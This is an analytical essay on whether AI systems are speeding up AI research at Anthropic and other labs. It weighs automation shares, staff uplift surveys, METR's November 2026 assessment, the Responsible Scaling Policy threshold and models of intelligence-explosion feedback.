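Statements that staff simply use AI are even weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that most used Claude frequently but said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

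### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's 26% is the figure closest to what most people mean by automation. Favaro and Wright, who wrote the September report for Anthropic, adopted a scale from the same Epoch AI project, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The shares below come from 杨's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, except the third row, which was calculated by subtraction.

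| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | About 64% or more |
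| 0 to 2 | AI adds nothing, is occasionally convenient, or speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives | Under 10% |

Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at the "leads" level was 1% in March, so it grew 26-fold in five months. They describe this work as completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. The word "autonomously" somewhat overstates the AI's independence, since a person still corrects its course at this level and Anthropic placed no work at level 5.

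The share of research done by AI can rise sharply even when AI ability is not improving any faster. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, and AI can lead each one once its ability passes some point between 50 and 60 on an imaginary scale. If ability rises by two points a month, the share stays at 0% until ability reaches 50, then climbs to 100% in five months. Anthropic's figures could show a similar effect, because so much of the work is now at level 3, one level below the cutoff. Extending the curve could therefore mislead if its steepness is taken as the speed of AI progress.

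The percentage also depends on how one counts tasks. Fixing a broken script and choosing the next model's design could each count as one task, though they differ enormously in value and in the hours they take. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. For instance, AI systems that pass results directly to one another may never need to write a summary memo.

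### Contributions to research

To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. This measure is closer to the disputed mechanism than AI's share of code or hours, because it concerns what the research achieves. It is also much harder to measure, since someone has to decide what counts as a contribution and how much each one is worth.

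Anthropic's best example is an experiment from April 2026. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

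However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The experiment shows that AI can do all the work between a well-posed question and an answer that a computer can check, which is a large part of research. It doesn't show what fraction of Anthropic's advances were made this way.

In a standard test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training, because the test has a fixed goal and the starting code leaves a lot of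 room for improvement.

It is hard to work out AI's share of research from collections of successes like these. METR (2026) noted in July that the size of AI's contributions is hard to compare with human effort and that reports favour the cases that worked. METR later had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If that is right, AI's share of the most important contributions was still small in October 2026, when its share of the code was probably above 90%.

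### Asking staff about uplift

None of these shares measures uplift, which is how much more a laboratory gets done because of AI. The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

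The company had also mentioned a fourfold uplift in its system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report on the model. This alarmed Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly because nobody outside could tell what the number meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings:

- *Serial labour acceleration* is how much faster every employee would have to work, with no AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. This includes meetings and thinking as well as coding.
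- *Parallel labour acceleration* is how many times larger the staff would have to be. It is worth less than the same serial figure, because ten people can rarely do in a day what one person does in ten.
- *Current work acceleration* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- *Fraction of work done by AI* is the kind of share that fills the company reports, and it is hard to convert into any of the others.

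Current work acceleration can be huge while the benefit is modest, because people choose different work when they have AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it without Claude, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic's earlier staff study found that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

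Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true figure had been 4, Redwood's median estimate of the time until an automated coder would have fallen from four years to about 1.3.

Staff surveys have a poor record. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises the same problem with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most tests of autonomous work.

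METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and its coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". A quick calculation shows which of these problems matters most. Even if all 16 people had been picked at random and had all said no, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, since

$$(1 - 0.17)^{16} \approx 0.05$$

With 15 answers the limit is 18%, so the missing response changes very little. The small sample is a more serious weakness, though even a larger sample would not have corrected a misjudgement that most of the staff shared. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. METR had far more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It still thought the catastrophic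 risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Inferring uplift from code

Thomas Kwa, writing on METR's website, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code. He stresses that the conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree with them. He treats research output *Y* as the product of two inputs, code and everything else:

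$$Y = (\text{code})^{\beta} \times (\text{everything else})^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, the uplift is

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

Extra code may be of little use without extra ideas, so Kwa tried a more general formula in which code and other work can be closer to substitutes, like butter and margarine, or closer to complements, like left and right shoes. The result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how far one can replace the other. If the two are complements, researchers have a reason to move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times faster for code output to have risen eightfold. That speed-up frees a lot of time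 for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise.

The pattern fails only when there is a strict bottleneck. Suppose each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each kind of work takes half of a researcher's time. If coding became instant, researchers could do twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. Kwa rules this case out because the amount of code could not rise eightfold.

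A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that this conclusion depends on people writing only the code they need. Another commenter described being able to test more product ideas, more cheaply, while finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, code output would rise sharply even with a hard limit on useful results.

Kwa acknowledges that AI may use more lines of code for the same job. In METR's trial, programmers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by the middle estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The uplift then falls to about 2 in a version of Kwa's model that also assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code. Researchers may also be building small tools they would never have written by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. But the basic model may understate the uplift, because it assumes that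 AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

### From uplift to AI progress

An uplift of 2.5 doesn't make AI improve 2.5 times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and because part of AI progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research suggests that software progress grows with the 0.55th power of labour acceleration when experimental computing power stays fixed, and that software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. For an uplift of *U*, the pace of AI progress is then multiplied by

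$$\frac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3}$$

| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Software progress | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 times faster | 1.2 times faster |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Median of Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 times faster | 1.8 times faster |

So when estimates of uplift differ by a factor of 2.6, the resulting estimates of the speed of AI progress differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The exponent is just as uncertain. Redwood Research finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these values a fourfold uplift makes AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster.

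Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of overall progress. The system card claimed that reaching it through staff productivity would take about ten times the observed uplift, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was 4-fold. Redwood Research's formula gives about 5.3-fold. This disagreement matters more for safety than the one about the survey, because a company that believes it needs a 40-fold uplift will think it is much further from the threshold than one that believes it needs 5.3-fold.

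Solving the formula for the uplift gives a rough check against later data. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's November assessment would require an uplift of about 3.7 if the exponent is 0.55, or about 11 if it is 0.3. The higher figure is close to Cotra's figure of ten.

### A bottleneck in numbers

A hypothetical research team shows how the various measures can diverge. At first, each finished result takes 50 hours of human work. AI then takes over writing the code and running the experiments, and people spend only an hour on each, giving instructions. But the AI writes twice as many lines of code for the same job, so reviewing the code takes people twice as long.

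| Human hours per result | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 10 | 1 |
| Reviewing code | 6 | 12 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 18 |

AI now writes all the code and does work that used to take up 80% of the team's time. Each person merges 5.6 times as much code as before but produces only 2.8 times as many results, going from one every 50 hours to one every 18.

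If the company's computers can run only 50% more experiments than before, results also rise by only 50%, however much time people have to spare. Each person has 23 of every 50 hours left over and may well use them to ask AI for dashboards and tools, which raises the code count further.

Human review and computing power both limit research in practice. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code. OpenAI says computing power also limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown significantly, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase.

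By the same arithmetic, output can jump suddenly. If AI took over most of the reviewing and cut it from 12 hours to 2, a result would take 8 hours instead of 18, and a team with enough computing power would produce 6.3 times as much as it did before AI, up from 2.8 times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than automating the first 80%, so modest gains so far are not good evidence that later gains will be modest. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change, and it estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

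### Narayanan's reply and the best answer to it

Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of automation levels in September 2026 with a short note on Substack. He argued that more delegation does not imply automation, faster progress, or an explosion. His main evidence was the modest gain in speed at software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code.

The companies' own data support him on automation. Anthropic rates none of its research as autonomous, and people at OpenAI intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

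He is right that the amount of work delegated to AI doesn't show that progress is faster, as the example of the invented team illustrates. But METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic using a separate method, and thinks AI caused most of the increase. Anyone who accepts that finding doesn't need to infer faster progress from delegation.

Anthropic's June essay best answers the rest of his argument, although it came out three months earlier. Anthropic concedes that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and that today's methods may never produce AI with that judgement. But Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If setting direction is less than a tenth of the work, people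 who do only that can each direct far more research than before. Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, and offers some early test results in support.

AI could speed up research considerably by taking over incremental work, even if its judgement did not improve. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest in almost no time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up of research labour at a factor of 20. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make AI progress about 3.8 times faster, which is close to an explosion even though people still choose every experiment. But the acceleration would not compound indefinitely. Once AI's part of the work takes almost no time, making the AI faster barely helps, and further acceleration has to come from AI taking over some of the last 5%, more computing power, or people choosing better experiments.

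The maximum speedup therefore depends on whether people's remaining share is really about 5%. Narayanan's description of software companies suggests that it is much larger. If half of the original work stays with people, research can go at most twice as fast, which would look much like a moderate increase in the pace of product releases. Research at an AI company may be easier to automate than product development, since much of it has a clear measure of success and fewer customers to satisfy. But Anthropic's single-digit figure is an assumption, and neither company has published how many hours its researchers spend on each kind of work. A record of those hours every few months, divided into Epoch AI's six phases, would be more informative than another rise in the share of code written by AI.

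The rise from 1% to 26% is only slightly more likely before an explosion than under gradual diffusion. An explosion requires the share to keep rising, but it could also reach 100% under Narayanan's account. A stall would be stronger evidence, and it would count against an explosion. Suppose the share had a 95% chance of continuing to rise over the next year if an explosion were coming, and a 70% chance under diffusion. Someone who initially gave an explosion a 25% probability would raise it to 31% after a continued rise, or cut it to about 5% after a stall. A substantial share of important work at level 5 would be much harder to reconcile with Narayanan's view that people will keep doing the work between tasks.

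## Are AI capabilities improving faster than before, and is AI the cause?

Determining whether progress has sped up requires several years of scores on a scale of capability; the share of research done by AI does not show this. On the best current evidence, Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025. Establishing that AI is the reason is harder, because the industry sped up similarly in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it.

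### Fitting slopes to an index

Analysts measure acceleration by plotting leading models' scores on an index such as the ECI against the models' release dates. They pick a date when the trend seems to bend, called the *breakpoint*, and fit a straight line to the scores on each side. Acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

The measured speedup can depend heavily on the breakpoint, where the earlier trend line ends and the later one begins. Around the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, progress on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, was 1.86 times the earlier rate with one breakpoint and 4.28 times with another. The later line was based on few models, and Mythos Preview scored far above the old trend, so a small change in where the later line started changed its slope a lot.

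When only one model stands out, it is also unclear whether progress has sped up or just made a one-time jump. Suppose an index has long risen by 10 points a year. A much larger model then adds 6 points at once, after which the index returns to rising by 10 points a year. The table shows what an analyst would find by measuring from just before the jump.

| Time since the jump | Total gain | Apparent yearly rate | Apparent acceleration |
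|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 points | 34 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 11 points | 22 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 16 points | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 26 points | 13 | 1.3 |

If the breakpoint were just after the jump, the answer would be 1.0 in every row. The apparent acceleration from a one-off jump therefore looks dramatic at first but fades as more models come out, unlike one caused by a real change of pace.

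The estimated acceleration depends just as much on the slope before the breakpoint, and a slow patch there can inflate it. Epoch AI's scores rise from 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 16.6 points a year. If the earlier period starts with DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104.0 in December 2021, the earlier rate is 9.9 points a year, so progress became 1.7 times as fast. If it starts with the first GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, the earlier rate is only 1.4 points a year, so progress became about 12 times as fast. The second estimate is unreliable because its earlier period covers only thirteen months and the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide.

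### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to measure acceleration inside an AI laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

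METR worked from records and interviews (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*) and did not try the unreleased models itself. One of its most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
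| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 across other ways of doing the analysis |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

The first row is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including evidence it could not publish. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the team supported it.

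The confidence interval in the second row makes the AECI result look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range runs from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and comes mostly from an assumption about how difficult the tasks are. The index puts tasks and models on one scale, so a model that solves the hardest tasks is credited with more progress if those tasks are assumed to be much harder than the ones just below them. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

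Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer unreleased models make that hard to defend, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. It is still possible that there was both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

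METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 2024 speed-up suggests another explanation, discussed below.

All these numbers come from tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models are close to the maximum score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. As more tests saturate, the index depends on the few that remain, and its slope becomes less reliable.

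### What the redactions leave

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on evidence missing from the report. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These data would help most in deciding whether progress will keep speeding up.

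Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one for anyone who worries about a race, because publishing a method for faster research could speed up every laboratory. For the same reason, the most useful evidence about an intelligence explosion may be the hardest to publish.

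The hidden evidence might not settle the question even if it were published. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside readers have an AECI result compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and a mostly independent team's word that the rest of the evidence points to about 2. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

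### The speed-up of 2024

Acceleration can happen without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before, and it dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch AI links the timing of the speedup to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. People developed these methods months before the first version of Claude Code, when agents were not yet good enough to do much of the research. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress by itself, so a doubling alone does not show that AI caused it.

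The writer nostalgebraist applied this point to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, by separating the ECI trend by company. The 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their trend steepened by a similar amount in late 2025, and this is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the leading edge of the industry should now be moving at four times its original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year or so later.

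This would also help explain the figure of 1.4. METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, was slow for Anthropic. But the data for all developers already include OpenAI's speed-up in that period, which makes the later slope look less exceptional.

METR partly agrees. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If both are true, AI took over from other causes while the overall pace stayed high. This is plausible because the gains from reinforcement learning should eventually slow down. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can at most double the share, and any further growth requires a larger total budget.

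*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If the gains from reinforcement learning did slow at Anthropic, something else must have kept progress going, and AI is the obvious candidate. But on nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after it sped up, which suggests that a doubled pace can last for some time with little help from AI.

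METR had reasons for preferring the first account, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them. The 80% is therefore an informed guess that outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the figure.

### Computing power and people

Larger training runs also produce better models, with or without AI assistance. But steady growth in training compute produces steady improvement, so compute can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

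Figures that Anthropic published a month later mostly support this. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that many of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic has clarified that the operation count includes reinforcement learning.

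A reply in the same thread points out that, because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with larger runs for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Those are among Anthropic's strongest models, so they strongly affect the later slope. Kaplan's figures make it unlikely that huge training runs explain Anthropic's progress in general, but they do not rule out that a larger run produced the jump at Mythos. On that question, readers have to rely on METR, which saw the company's training data.

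Better algorithms can also come from people rather than AI, and people find more of them when they can run more experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a company multiplied the computing power it gives to experiments but kept its training runs the same size, its models would improve faster even if AI did none of the work. Tadepalli suspects this happened at Anthropic.

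Hiring could have had a similar effect. Brinsa reports two accounts from Anthropic researchers, which could both be true. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The other said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the researchers test far more ideas. As with training compute, staff and experiments would have to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration. A company could publish both growth rates without revealing its methods. In September, Anthropic proposed to report regularly on how it divides its computing power, but during METR's visit it dropped a planned check of the split between work on capabilities and work on safety.

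A different scale could help to separate the causes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. It comes from the pretraining *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

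$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki published OpenAI's record going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan sees this as a drawback in using it as a basis for limits on AI development, because it misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks it is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. But the same property is useful for finding the cause of an acceleration. If the AECI sped up in late 2025 while loss kept falling at its old rate, the extra progress probably came from reinforcement learning or other later training, as nostalgebraist suggests. If loss also began to fall faster, and training compute did not grow faster, researchers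 must have been improving pretraining more quickly. That would fit a general speed-up of research better, but it would not show whether AI or extra staff had caused it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed itself to a definition of "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safeguards to the abilities of its models. As Cotra summarises the version in effect since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects two things:

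- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled its pace. METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

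By early November, Anthropic had changed its position. It said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

She may be right, but the wording leaves room for doubt. The policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, and METR warned that the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The AECI also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. And if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, then AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of

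$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

Whether this is enough depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only much of it. The gap between 1.8 and 2 is much smaller than METR's range of 1.3 to 3. A company that waited for clear proof that it had passed 2 might not get it until its true acceleration was well past 3.

### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's doubts

Cotra argues that a doubling implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. If software normally supplies a share $s$ of the progress, and training compute supplies the rest and keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by a factor $m$ for the total to double:

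$$(1 - s) + s\,m = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

With $s$ between one half and two-thirds, $m$ lies between 2.5 and 3, which matches her figures. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to software progress, as she assumes, labour has to grow by the square of $m$, or 4 to 9 times, unless experiments speed up as well.

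Her last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more labour just to keep the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, AI must be making researchers about ten times faster. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Each step magnifies errors in the one before. If the true acceleration were 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, the same formulas would give a software speed-up of 1.6 to 1.8 and a labour speed-up of only about 3. That labour figure is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which he based on the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is closer to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra says the true number could be substantially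 higher or lower than hers.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reports seeing no runaway acceleration in AI progress. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself but thinks the feedback is too weak to cause such acceleration. On the best data he had, the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

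He published this in late September. METR's report came out six weeks later and makes his claim of no acceleration harder to defend. It weakens his main argument much less, because a feedback loop that later fades could also double the pace in its first year.

Naam and Cotra both argue that progress gets harder and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. Cotra concludes that AI's help must already be enormous and growing, and that it will soon more than offset the difficulty, while Naam concludes that the difficulty will offset most of the help. In effect, they disagree about whether the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1.

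### Data that would separate them

Naam's view gains support if the pace stays at twice the old rate, and Cotra's does if it doubles again. dprkay quotes a rise of about 29 points a year from METR's fit to the AECI, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. The table projects three possible courses from there. In the last one, the yearly rate climbs smoothly from 29 to 58 points over twelve months.

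| What happens to the pace | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the old rate | 8 points | 15 points |
| It stays at the new rate | 14.5 points | 29 points |
| It doubles again | 17 points | 42 points |

A return to the old rate would show up fairly soon, and would suggest that the acceleration was mostly a jump or a temporary gain from reinforcement learning. Another doubling of the rate would take longer to recognise. After six months, it would put scores on Epoch AI's index less than 3 points above a steady pace, which is too little to trust when even Gemini 3 Pro's score has an uncertainty range about 7 points wide. After a year, the difference would be 13 points, which would be easy to see. But Cotra's naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence at about the same time, so a government that relied on the index alone could find out too late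 to act.

Evidence about the cause could come sooner from other companies. OpenAI has already switched to reasoning models, so a late switch could not explain a second lasting speed-up there. If OpenAI's training compute, staff and experiments had not also begun to grow faster, AI would be the most likely explanation. If OpenAI instead kept its 2025 pace while its agents did more and more of the research, that would favour nostalgebraist's account of what happened at Anthropic.

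The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted could also give earlier warning, because a company can measure an improvement in training efficiency before it releases a model that uses it. If Anthropic published only the growth rate of those estimates every quarter, and an outside evaluator checked it, readers could see whether improvements were arriving faster without learning what they were.

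## Would faster research keep compounding, and what would show it?

A laboratory that doubles its pace of progress once could be seeing either an intelligence explosion or gradual diffusion. AI might have taken over enough of the work to double the pace but be unable to raise it much further, or the doubling might be the first in a long run of ever quicker doublings, which only an explosion would produce. Whether such a run follows depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, and on several bottlenecks that the usual estimates of *r* leave out.

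### Where *r* comes from

The standard model, which economists first used for whole economies, has two ingredients. More researchers make software improve faster, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If $S$ is the level of software and $L$ is the amount of research labour, the growth rate of software is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{a}S^{-b}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $a$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

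Once AI does all the research, the level of software also determines the amount of labour. If a new method halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So $L$ is proportional to $S$, and

$$\text{growth rate} \;\propto\; S^{a-b} = S^{b(r-1)}, \qquad r = \frac{a}{b}$$

With $b = 1$, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ if *r* is 1.5, and by $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$ if *r* is 0.8.

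Suppose that software doubled every 4.5 months before full automation, and that full automation at first doubles the pace. The table shows what happens next, with the pace as a multiple of the pace before automation.

| Doublings of software since automation | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Two | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Five | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
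| Time taken by five doublings | 15 months | 11 months | 6 months |

At first all three laboratories look the same. Even where the feedback loop is weakening, progress stays above its old pace for more than a year.

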